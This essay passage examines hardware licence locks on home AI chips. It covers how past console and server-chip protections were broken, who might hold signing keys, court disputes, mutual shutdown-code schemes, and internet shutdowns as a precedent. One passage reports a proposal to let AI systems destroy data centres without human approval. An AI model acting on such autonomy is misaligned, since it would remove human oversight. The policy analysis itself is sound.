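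The Xbox One's 12 years should also count for less, because Microsoft offers a developer mode in which owners can run their own apps. De Meo points out in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that a partial break released by hackers in 2024 gave them control of the same part of the system that developer mode opens. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the hackers had used, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) describes the console as a low priority for hackers for its whole life.

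On the other hand, some of these locks may have failed earlier than the table shows. A company that opens phones for the police, or a smuggler with locked AI chips, has good reason to keep a flaw secret. The dates in the table show when ordinary owners could first have heard of a break.

Designers of AI chip locks therefore have a practical reason to leave home users alone. If a lock let small machines run anything, as in the permanent baseline that Petrie and colleagues propose, hobbyists would have little reason to attack it, though smugglers and AI developers would still have plenty. A lock on every gaming card would give all three groups the same target, and a break found by one could spread to the others.

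### Attacks on server chips

Data-centre processors have trusted modes, which encrypt a program's memory so that even the server's operator can't read it. They use attestation to prove to a customer that the protection is on. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on these modes. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a home-made probe between a processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could then forge attestation reports, including ones that undermined the equivalent protection for Nvidia's AI chips. Battering RAM, published that autumn, attacked older memory with a device that cost about $50.

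Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed these modes to resist someone with physical access to the machine. That may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but the owner of a home machine always has physical access.

These attacks would help an owner more against some controls than others. Forged reports could fool a service that checks what software a machine is running. A stolen identity key could defeat a location check, the weakness that led Tee and Happel to propose fingerprints. Neither would produce an operating licence, because the key that signs licences is never on the owner's chip.

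### Laws against removing a lock

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to do so. EU countries have similar rules under a 2001 directive. Every three years the US Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. Phone owners have had an exemption for installing their own software since 2010, but the Librarian has refused console owners' requests for a general exemption. An exemption doesn't allow anyone else to distribute the tool an exempt owner needs.

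Sony relied partly on this law in January 2011, when it sued Hotz and the group behind the December talk. A court let Sony demand records from Google, Twitter and others, including the internet addresses of people who had visited Hotz's blog. Hotz denied wrongdoing and settled in March, agreeing not to bypass protection on any Sony device and to pay $10,000 each time he distributed hacking tools or details. IEEE Spectrum recounts that he had already published his method by then, so the suit couldn't lock the consoles again, though it could discourage other researchers.

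It isn't clear that section 1201 would cover an operating licence. In 2004 an appeals court refused to let the printer company Lexmark use it against a maker of chips for rival cartridges, partly because Lexmark's lock controlled the use of a printer rather than access to a copyrighted work. A licence that meters a chip's arithmetic looks similar to Lexmark's lock. Replacing a card's firmware is legally riskier for the owner, because firmware is a copyrighted program. A government that required locks could avoid the question by making it an offence to tamper with them.

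Such a law would probably affect the supply of unlocking tools more than individuals' behaviour. The police wouldn't know that Marta had unlocked the card in her cupboard, unless the card was meant to report regularly and had stopped. But while NiceHash could announce its unlocker on Twitter, someone offering a similar tool for a compulsory lock would have to hide, and owners would find it harder to tell a real tool from malware.

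### What to expect from a lock on AI chips

These cases are similar enough to the firmware version of an operating licence to support a rough estimate. On a popular gaming card, the licence would probably last one to three years before ordinary owners could bypass it. The Switch's lock and the mining limiter, which both involved Nvidia, each lasted just over a year. Nvidia may have become much more careful since then, and a lock as good as the Xbox One's could last longer than the card. But a compulsory lock would attract far more effort to break it than that console did, some of it from well-funded organisations.

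The embedded version should hold much longer, because its thousands of blocks would make the Xbox One method very hard to repeat. If disturbing one block works 1% of the time, defeating ten independent blocks at the same instant would work about once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries. An attacker might do better by defeating the blocks one at a time, if each stayed open while the attacker worked on the next. At an average of 100 tries per block, 10,000 blocks would take a million tries, similar to the effort behind the Xbox One break.

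Petrie proposes preventing this by having the blocks make their checks at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance to zero when they sense a disturbance. Cutting into the circuits is harder on new AI chips than on an old console because the chips' features are too small for most common editing tools to resolve. The attacker would also have to avoid damaging the chip, since a few broken adders would make it give wrong answers, while an unlocked console is still useful if its sound doesn't work.

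A lock that stopped Petrie's secret project would also be too expensive for a household to defeat, even though an owner needs to unlock only one chip. If unlocking cost $500 a chip, for instance, the project could unlock 10,000 chips for only $5 million. Owners of home machines would therefore depend on a mistake that affects every chip of a model, such as a logic error repeated in all the blocks or a leaked signing key. Petrie's suggestion of mixing several block designs in one chip would make the logic error less useful.

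AI models are now good at finding software flaws, which helps both chipmakers and attackers. A chipmaker can use them to check boot code before it becomes permanent, and 19 KB is not much to check. Such a check might well have caught the mistake in the Switch. But the chipmaker can do this only once, with the models of that year, while attackers can search the same code with better models for as long as people use the chip. For firmware that the maker can update, the advantage probably goes to whoever finds the flaw first. Models help less with attacks like Gaasedelen's, which needed custom equipment and many tries on a real console.

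The embedded version might therefore hold for more than ten years, though this guess is much less certain because nobody has built one. If owners retired 15% of locked cards a year, 72% would still be in use after two years but only 20% after ten, so a later break would unlock far fewer cards. The chipmaker could also fix the flaw in new cards, and an owner who wanted an unlocked one would then have to find an old card that still had it.

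## Who would hold the key, and what that means for the owner

A lock built into a chip's circuits might last as long as the card does. Throughout that time, the owner's agent would depend on whoever signs the licences and on anyone who can give the signer orders. There are five main candidates to hold the signing key.

| Key holder | Who could give it orders | What a refused owner could do |
|---|---|---|
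| The chipmaker | Courts and governments wherever it does business | Sue it, or buy another brand |
| The chipmaker's home state | Its own legislature and courts | Sue, with better prospects at home than from abroad |
| A rival state under a treaty | Its own leaders | Ask their own government to protest |
| An international body | Its member states | Petition the body, or sue the national authority that acts for it |
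| The owner | A court or police force in the same country | Argue the case, usually before anything stops |

### The chipmaker

Nvidia doesn't want to hold the key. In the company's August 2025 statement, Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping the power to stop a car remotely after selling it. Some American car lenders already do something similar. In 2014 Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg of The New York Times reported that lenders had fitted about two million cars with devices that stop them from starting if the borrower falls behind on payments. One mother in Las Vegas couldn't drive her sick daughter to hospital as a result. But those borrowers had agreed to the device to get a loan, while the owner of a locked graphics card would have paid in full.

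Could a court make Nvidia use such a switch? HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* likens Nvidia's position to Apple's refusal to help the FBI get into a mass shooter's iPhone. In February 2016, a federal magistrate used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the phone. Apple objected that no law could make it build a tool it didn't have. The FBI then found another way in and withdrew, so no higher court ruled on Apple's objection.

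In 1977, however, the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the same Act that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled on a suspect's line, partly because helping took so little effort. A chipmaker with a working licence server would be in much the same position. It could stop Marta's card simply by leaving her out of the next day's renewals. At present Nvidia can answer that it has no way to stop a card, which is probably its best legal defence.

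Governments can also give orders that cover a whole country. In October 2019 Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate all their accounts to comply with a US presidential order. Three weeks later the US government gave Adobe permission to continue. A key holder under a similar order would have to stop renewing every card in the country until it got the same permission.

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so it could listen in. Reber mentions flaws that hostile parties could exploit, but the most famous flaw let users get around the government's access. The researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994 that this took about 65,000 tries on average, because the check that enforced the access was only 16 bits long. The Center for AI Safety rejects the comparison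 for location checks because they can't read a chip's data or switch the chip off. That argument wouldn't apply to an operating licence, which can't read data either but does switch the chip off.

Nvidia also faces pressure from governments other than its own. The H20 is a data-centre chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. In late July 2025, soon after the United States lifted restrictions on the chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about alleged vulnerabilities in it, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, but gave no public evidence of a backdoor. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) says Reber's statement repeated the company's denial, and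 notes that he used to work on cybersecurity for the US government. That background might reassure American customers more than Chinese ones.

Nvidia lost some trust in the dispute over a power it says it doesn't have. If it did hold a key, Washington could order it to refuse renewals in China while Beijing ordered it to keep signing them. Nvidia would probably obey Washington, because its managers could go to prison in the United States if it didn't, and Chinese owners would know that when they bought the card.

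### The home state, and the Anthropic ruling

A state could hold the key itself or tell the chipmaker how to use it. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 essay in an Oxford journal of international affairs, explains how the United States could impose such controls on its own. All the most advanced AI chips rely on American technology at some point in their production, so the US government can make a control a condition of export. It has already used this authority to stop foreign factories from making AI chips for Chinese designers. Export law wouldn't cover cards sold inside the United States, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law for those.

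Owners in the key holder's country could at least go to court, but a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War suggests that courts may give them only limited protection. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

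Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. According to Gellis and Masnick's *supply chain risk* (2026), the Northern District of California found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

In September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on a narrower exclusion, from the department's own supply chain. The 2018 law behind the exclusion covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt" its use. By two to one, the judges found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed such a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what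 government users asked. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority therefore accepted a supplier's ability to influence its model as a security risk, based on those restrictions and doubts rather than any act of sabotage.

The ruling may not last. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

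If the reasoning survives, it applies even more clearly to a chip lock, because a key holder can "deny" the use of a machine far more completely than Anthropic can by training Claude to decline some tasks. A government that thinks this way would hardly let a company or a foreign state hold the key to its own computers, and would probably exempt them or insist on holding the key itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government by arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty". Someone who runs a small business on a home agent could make the same complaint about a key holder.

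The law gives that person no similar remedy, because it governs only what federal agencies buy. The appeals court also deferred heavily to the executive. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks. If a ministry cited national security in refusing Marta's renewal, a court might defer similarly. If a chipmaker held the key and refused to do what the government wanted, the government could punish it by cancelling its contracts, without having to prove that it could order the company to comply.

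### A rival state's "continue" messages

Plan A, the policy scenario for getting safely to 2040, would give part of the key to a foreign power. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the idea in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American data-centre chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If one side broke the agreement and raced towards superintelligence, the other could stop sending codes, which would shut down those chips without a missile strike. Kokotajlo accepts that someone might hack such a system. As a backup, each country could build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, such as Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones.

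This is Petrie's dead man's switch with a rival government holding the key. No American court could order the Chinese government to send a code. An American whose chip stopped working could only ask the US government to complain, presumably while relations between the two countries were terrible.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that either country would cut the other off. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between keeping its own data centres and starting an exchange in which both countries lost theirs. An exchange would bring certain and enormous losses, and it might not help China win the race. Forethought considers letting reliable AI systems decide to destroy data centres without human approval, which would at least make the threat believable.

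*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, raises the opposite worry, that a government might withhold the codes for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so because its economy depended less on GPUs than America's, or an unstable president might do so on impulse. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but experts would have to argue over whether a dangerous AI project had started. The review also criticizes Plan A for offering no procedure for settling disputes before a government withholds the codes.

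Home machines aren't part of the scheme, but a retired data-centre chip would still need its codes if someone were allowed to buy it for home use. That owner would then depend on two governments, since either could halt the chip. Suppose each had a 2% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the other. Over ten years, the chance of at least one halt would be

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> = 18% with one government, and

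1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33% with two.

The real figures for data centres might be much lower because of fear of retaliation. That fear would protect home machines less, because cutting off some hobbyists abroad would do little harm to either government.

### An international body, or the owner

An international body would be less likely to use the key in a quarrel between two countries, but its members would still decide when to use it, and some would have more say than others. In *Introducing Plan A*, countries other than the United States and China take part as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so an owner in Portugal would be subject to rules that Portugal had little power to change.

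Individuals have found it very hard to challenge bodies of this kind. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it suspected of links to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Neither showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing first. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights, but the UN kept him on its list until 2012. If someone's chip licence lapsed because of a similar list, their card might wear out before they got an answer.

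The last candidate is the owner. If Marta held her own key, the lock would protect her against theft, since a burglar couldn't run the card without her licences. Reber approves of features like this, such as remote wipe on a phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. No one else could use the lock to override her, but the state could still stop her agent. Police could seize the server with a warrant, or a court could order her to switch it off and jail her if she refused. In Britain, police can also demand encryption keys, and refusing is a crime.

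If Marta held the key herself, the state would still have a good deal of power over her, but it would have to act house by house, with police officers, paperwork and a reason that satisfies a judge. That would make it expensive to treat every owner as a suspect. A central key holder could stop a million cards with one change to a database.

### What the owner loses if nobody uses the power

Suppose the key holder is honest and renews every licence for ten years, so Marta's agent never stops. The earlier calculation measured the harm of a threat by multiplying the chance of a halt by what she would lose. The chance here was zero, so by that calculation she has lost nothing.

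The philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still a slave, because the master could start giving them tomorrow and nobody would stop him. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and to dominate someone is to have the power to interfere in their choices at will. On this view, Marta runs her agent only because the key holder lets her. Even if she never hears from the ministry, she has a reason to keep it happy that the owner of an unlocked card doesn't.

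Two other philosophers, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have replied that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will never give an order, they see little loss of freedom in his being able to give one. This is a fair objection to Pettit's example, but it applies less well to a chip lock. Nobody can say who will run the ministry in ten years, so the owner has to accept the lock without knowing how likely interference is.

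Pettit's argument doesn't rule out every lock, because he thinks power doesn't dominate people who can force it to serve their interests. Fair laws and independent courts are meant to give people that control. A key holder that could refuse renewals only for published reasons and after a hearing would therefore dominate Marta much less. The argument is strongest when the key holder is a rival state, because she can't sue it or vote out its government.

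**The argument from ownership** starts with what a buyer expects to get. Vipra draws on *The End of Ownership* (2016), in which the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz describe how sellers of digital goods use licences to keep control of things customers thought they had bought. In a notorious 2009 case, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles after learning that the publisher had no right to sell them. Amazon apologised and gave refunds. When it settled a lawsuit with a student who had lost the use of his notes, it promised not to delete books from American Kindles again, with an exception for court orders.

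Traditionally, a sale ends most of the seller's legal control. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark couldn't use its patents to stop people from refilling printer cartridges it had already sold. But a chip lock works whether or not the seller has a legal right to control the chip. Marta might legally own her card outright and still be unable to use it, and winning a lawsuit wouldn't give her a valid licence.

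Vipra also worries about function creep, in which a tool spreads beyond its original purpose. Police forces have introduced facial recognition to find missing children and ended up using it for mass surveillance. She predicts that chip controls will push rivals such as China to build their own chips. The controls would then fail at their main purpose, while governments would keep their new power over everyone else. Her essay is mainly about companies and academics that train models, and she presents the worst outcomes with more certainty than the evidence supports. But she has a good point about who would escape the controls, because a household can't build its own chip industry as a large country can.

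A reader makes a more general objection in the discussion under the review of Plan A. The reader argues that for any plan that handles the risks of AI without concentrating power, there is a neighbouring plan that is identical except that it gives the power to the people who carry it out. It would always be rational, on this argument, for those people to choose the neighbouring plan.

The reader's example is privacy. Plan A would require suppliers to delete some users' conversations immediately, a rule called zero data retention. According to the review, the strict version would cover at most the computing power of 100,000 H100s, while up to 100 billion H100s' worth would have no such rule. Even this small protection would be easy to drop, because the rest of the plan doesn't depend on it. An exemption for home machines would be easy to drop for the same reason, and removing it might mean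 changing a single line of code in the licence server.

"Always" is too strong, because governments include people who disagree, some of whom believe in limits. One of Plan A's authors replies that power can be more or less concentrated, that several governments sharing it, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than one dictator, and that the objection applies to every rival plan too. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against its alternatives, but it is less reassuring for owners, because the mutual distrust that stops each government from cheating the other does not stop both from cheating their citizens. Both could drop the exemption for homes without either losing anything to its rival.

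### Reasons to accept the dependence

Law already limits dangerous property, and few people regard that as domination. Alexander compares chip rules to the rules for controlled drugs, and governments also license cars and forbid private citizens to keep smallpox. In many American states, courts even order convicted drunk drivers to use a lock that keeps the car from starting until they breathe into it. But that lock follows a conviction and applies to one person. Requiring a lock in every home card would be like requiring one in every car, and would need a much better reason.

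In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says that nobody knows what will happen once open-weight models match systems that can find and exploit serious software flaws. Punishing the culprit afterwards works for drunk driving but not for a pandemic. If home agents could cause harm on that scale, they would be more like smallpox than like cars, and the ownership objection to chip controls would be much weaker.

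The second reply is that most people's agents already depend on a supplier with far more control over them than a key holder would have over Marta's. Alexander describes about a dozen OpenAI employees debating whether to tell the police about a user's violent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had banned the account but decided not to call them, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. Alexander also recounts how the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. Everyone who had built an agent on it lost the model at once.

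This is true, but it compares a locked home machine with a rented agent, when the owner's alternative is an unlocked home machine. Someone who moved an agent home to escape a supplier wouldn't be consoled that suppliers are worse. The loss might also affect people who rent agents. In the discussion of Plan A, the review's author compares open-weight models to strong encryption, which benefits even people who never use it. If enough ordinary people have it, a government can't treat using it as a sign of guilt, and anyone who starts to fear surveillance can switch. Another participant doubts that this helps much when only a few technically skilled people run their own models. The encryption argument should get stronger as home machines become ordinary retail products.

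The best reply is that owners may be worse off without any controls. Kokotajlo expects an unrestricted race to leave one to three companies doing most of the world's work, with the companies' owners choosing the AI's values in private. Biased chatbots could swing elections without anyone noticing, and whoever commanded armies of robots would eventually hold the real power. Someone who owned a personal agent might then have full control of their graphics card but little power over anything else. Kokotajlo's team gives the alternative, Plan A or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

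Plan A might not spread power out, either. Forethought points out that the plan would help China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, China might win the race, and Forethought thinks that would probably produce a single global dictator. Forethought still sympathises with the plan because it expects the lower risk of an AI takeover to outweigh this danger.

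Even if Kokotajlo is right about the race, his argument supports controlling data centres, not home machines. He estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for advancing AI, and says there is no need to track down people's laptops. A lock on Marta's card would do almost nothing to control that race, and she would still have all the disadvantages of depending on the key holder.

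## Internet shutdowns as evidence of how governments use a switch

No government has yet had the power to stop the AI chips in people's homes from working, so nobody knows how governments would use it. But governments have been cutting off internet access for about 20 years, and researchers have recorded when they do it, how long the shutdowns last, and how much courts can do about them.

### How a government turns off the internet

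A government rarely runs every network itself. But phone and internet companies need its permission to operate, and their licence or the telecoms law usually requires them to suspend service when ordered. When Egypt cut off its internet in 2011, Vodafone said it had to comply because Egyptian law let the authorities issue such an order.

The bluntest way to comply with a shutdown order is to withdraw routes. Networks tell one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If a network stops announcing its addresses, routers elsewhere cannot send traffic to it, and it disappears from the global internet. A company or a state-run gateway can also leave the routes up and discard the traffic, block particular apps, or throttle connections until they are too slow to use. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital-rights group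 Access Now, describes how Togo throttled its internet from 9 am to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September 2025.

### How often they do it

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11, together two thirds of the total. The table lists four of the triggers. Some shutdowns had two triggers, such as a protest over an election.

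| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams, to prevent cheating | 11 | 6 |

These circumstances may differ from the reasons governments give. Authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest shutdowns, and when they did, they usually cited national security or public safety.

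The totals depend on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now includes blocks on a single app, but it counts all the disruptions in an exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns included 36 nationwide disruptions. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* uses a different counting method and lists 916 shutdowns over seven years. Of these, 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days.

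### Egypt, Iran and Kashmir

Protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the country's main internet companies withdrew about 3,500 routes within minutes of one another, cutting off nearly all of a country of 80 million people. Mobile phone calls also stopped for about a day. Noor, a smaller provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Access returned on 2 February, after five days, and Mubarak resigned nine days later. The OECD estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at $90 million.

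Iran has done this repeatedly and has got better at it:

| Shutdown | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Just under 5 days | Nearly all access to the global internet |
| Autumn 2022 | About 100 hours, spread over two weeks of nights | Mobile internet only |
| June 2025 | 4 days | The global internet, except for approved access |
| January 2026 | About 17 days | Nearly everything, at first including Iran's domestic network |
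| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | 87 days | The global internet, while the domestic network stayed up |

*A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, calls Iran's 2019 route withdrawals "blunt force". In later shutdowns Iran mostly left its routes in place. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that routes to 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks were still visible from networks elsewhere during the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, while a central gateway silently discarded the traffic. At the lowest point in 2026, a scan of the whole internet found about 10,000 devices in Iran, compared with 935,000 in early January.

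The January shutdown came during mass protests, and the longer one began with the American and Israeli attack on 28 February. About 90 million people lost access. On the day the government announced the end of the shutdown, Iranian traffic peaked at only 40% of the year's highest level, and 91.6% of the country's web requests came from Tehran, according to Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic.

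Democracies also shut down the internet. On 4 August 2019, the night before India's government ended the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, the authorities cut off phones and the internet across much of the state of about 12 million people. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown, and on 10 January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that India's constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. The court barred governments from suspending access indefinitely and required them to publish their orders and show that they were necessary and proportionate.

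The court did not order the authorities to turn the internet back on. Two weeks later they allowed slow mobile access to 301 approved websites. Fast mobile internet returned in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

### Whether shutdowns stop protests

*Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2014) studies Egypt's shutdown by mapping where people protested in Cairo each day. On 28 January, with phones and the internet off, protests spread from Tahrir Square to many more parts of the city. Hassanpour argues that the shutdown helped cause this, because people who had been following events at home went out to see for themselves, and neighbours organised face to face. But organisers had already called a large protest for that Friday, so it would probably have been large anyway.

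Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) matches daily records of protests in India's states in 2016 with records of the many internet shutdowns there. Violent protest grew more from day to day during a shutdown than when people were online, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot.

Other evidence, however, suggests that shutdowns reduce protests. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) compared countries statistically and found that shutdowns tended to go with fewer protests. This is weaker evidence about cause, since a government that cuts off the internet probably also arrests protesters. In Iran, documented protests fell from more than 100 to zero, according to L'Orient Today. But security forces killed thousands of people that month, which would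 keep protesters off the streets with or without the internet, and a shutdown also makes protests much harder to document.

Shutdowns may be more useful for hiding violence than for preventing protest. In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes compared nationwide shutdowns in Syria with daily records of killings and found that the government killed significantly more people while the network was down. Rosson and Anthonio link 70 of the 2025 shutdowns to murder, torture or other grave abuses.

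Taken together, the studies don't show that shutdowns reliably calm a country, yet governments keep ordering them. A government might likewise halt home agents without good evidence that doing so would help.

### Getting round a shutdown, and getting a court to end one

People in Egypt used old modems to dial internet providers abroad over ordinary phone lines. In later shutdowns, people have used foreign SIM cards near borders, satellite dishes, and apps that pass messages directly from phone to phone. During a five-day blackout in Tanzania in October 2025, activists sent videos of the police crackdown out of the country in small batches.

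Governments have adapted by cutting off satellite internet, which they did 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that most circumvention tools were useless in the first days, although more worked by late January. Even when a method works, few people may be able to afford it. The Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes residents of Tehran paying about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly 100 times the usual price.

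Courts have usually ruled too late to stop a shutdown. A West African regional court ruled in 2020 that Togo's 2017 shutdown was illegal and ordered compensation, but Togo throttled its internet again five years later. The same court ruled against Senegal in 2025. An Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two of his ministers the equivalent of $90 million over the 2011 shutdown, but a higher court cancelled the fine in 2018.

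India's ruling may have done more good. Access Now counted about 120 shutdowns in the country in 2019 and 65 in 2025, though other things also changed in those years.

In Sudan, a court did act during a shutdown. In June 2019 a lawyer, Abdelazim Hassan, won an order making his phone company reconnect him. He had sued only on his own behalf, so for a while he was one of very few people in the country with mobile internet. He went back to court, and two weeks later the judges ordered companies to reconnect everyone.

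### How a chip switch would differ

An internet shutdown takes many people to carry out. On 8 January 2026 the Iranian government told Irancell, a mobile operator with about 70 million active SIM cards, to join the shutdown. Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports that Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls, and that the authorities replaced him with a military veteran. The government controlled parts of the internet directly, but it needed Irancell's compliance to switch off the mobile network. The delay didn't save the protesters, but someone at any operator might hesitate, leak the order or refuse it. By contrast, a chip's licence server could stop signing renewals without the cooperation of any company in the chip owner's country.

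A government could also use the switch against one person, as Iran already does with phones. Filterwatch (2024), an Iranian digital-rights project, found that officials had deactivated activists' SIM cards without a court order, and that the activists then couldn't change the phone number linked to their bank accounts. In RFE/RL's *Speak Out, Lose Service*, a man says officials cut off his SIM card and would restore it only if he deleted his critical posts and published material in favour of the state. Radio Farda, RFE/RL's Persian service, learned that they had told him to post up to 20 times. A ministry could impose the same conditions on Marta's licence.

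**Workarounds** would help Marta less than they help someone who has lost the internet. An Iranian can get around a shutdown with a satellite dish, because any connection to the outside will do. If a key holder refused to renew Marta's licence, she would be refused however she connected to its server. She would need a different machine or a way to break the lock.

A chip halt would also be harder for outsiders to detect than an internet shutdown. Researchers in Canada and Georgia could measure Iran's shutdown because devices there stopped responding to their messages. Graphics cards don't normally respond to messages from outsiders, so if a key holder quietly refused 500 renewals, its own records might be the only complete evidence.

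However, the governments that shut down the internet most often wouldn't necessarily control the chips. Access Now counted only one shutdown in the United States and two in China in 2025, although the count misses much of China's permanent censorship. Myanmar's generals can order a local phone company to suspend service, but they would have to persuade Nvidia or Washington to disable a chip. The record of such governments is therefore weak evidence of how Nvidia or Washington would use chip controls.

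A different danger arises if the signing key is held abroad, because a foreign power could then shut off a country's chips. Rosson and Anthonio counted 18 shutdowns in 2025 that were imposed from outside the affected country or territory. These are still a small minority, because a foreign power usually has to damage cables, jam signals or hack a network. With chip licences, it would only have to stop signing them. A large country that disliked this might insist, as a condition of sale, that cards inside its borders get their licences from a local office. Its own government could then switch off the cards, much as it can switch off the phone network.

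Governments may also have less reason to use a chip switch than to shut down the internet. They cut internet access mainly to stop people from organising and sending video, and a home agent that sorts mail helps little with either. As long as that is true, chip halts would probably be rarer than internet shutdowns.

### Whether the cost holds governments back

Halting every AI chip in a country would also stop the chips in hospitals, banks and factories, which might make a government hesitate. Internet shutdowns have the same drawback, which seems to have made governments more careful about how much they switch off, but not much less willing to order shutdowns.

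Egypt kept the stock exchange's internet provider online for three days after cutting off the others. In 2022, Iran suspended mobile internet at night but left home and office connections running, which IODA interprets as an attempt to limit the economic and political damage. Most shutdowns are short, which also fits this explanation, although some are short because they are imposed during exams that last a few hours.

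The cost didn't stop Iran from shutting down the internet in 2026. According to the Associated Press, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect losses at about twice that. Over 87 days, the direct losses alone would come to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion. About 10 million people in Iran have jobs that depend on the internet. Iran Human Rights Monitor (2026) cites the UN human rights office's finding that the January shutdown disrupted emergency services. The government was fighting a war and had just put down an uprising, and it evidently considered the losses acceptable.

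The government also spared the people whose complaints it cared about. Senior officials had "white" SIM cards with access to the global internet, and the government extended these to some professions under pressure. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, a trial gave business people access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. On 14 April the government launched "Internet Pro", which IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes as unfiltered access for state bodies and authorised businesses while everyone else stayed on the domestic network.

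*Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (Alimardani, 2026) describes the government offering connectivity in return for spreading its message. *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (ASL19, 2026) found that approved accounts kept posting steadily on X while the public was cut off. The Jerusalem Post reported that even the head of Iran's judiciary complained of "discriminatory and corrupt" allocation of the white SIM cards.

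These exemptions probably helped the shutdown last, because a merchant with Internet Pro had less reason to demand that the government reconnect everyone and more to lose by annoying it. The exemptions took months to arrange, and digital retail collapsed despite them.

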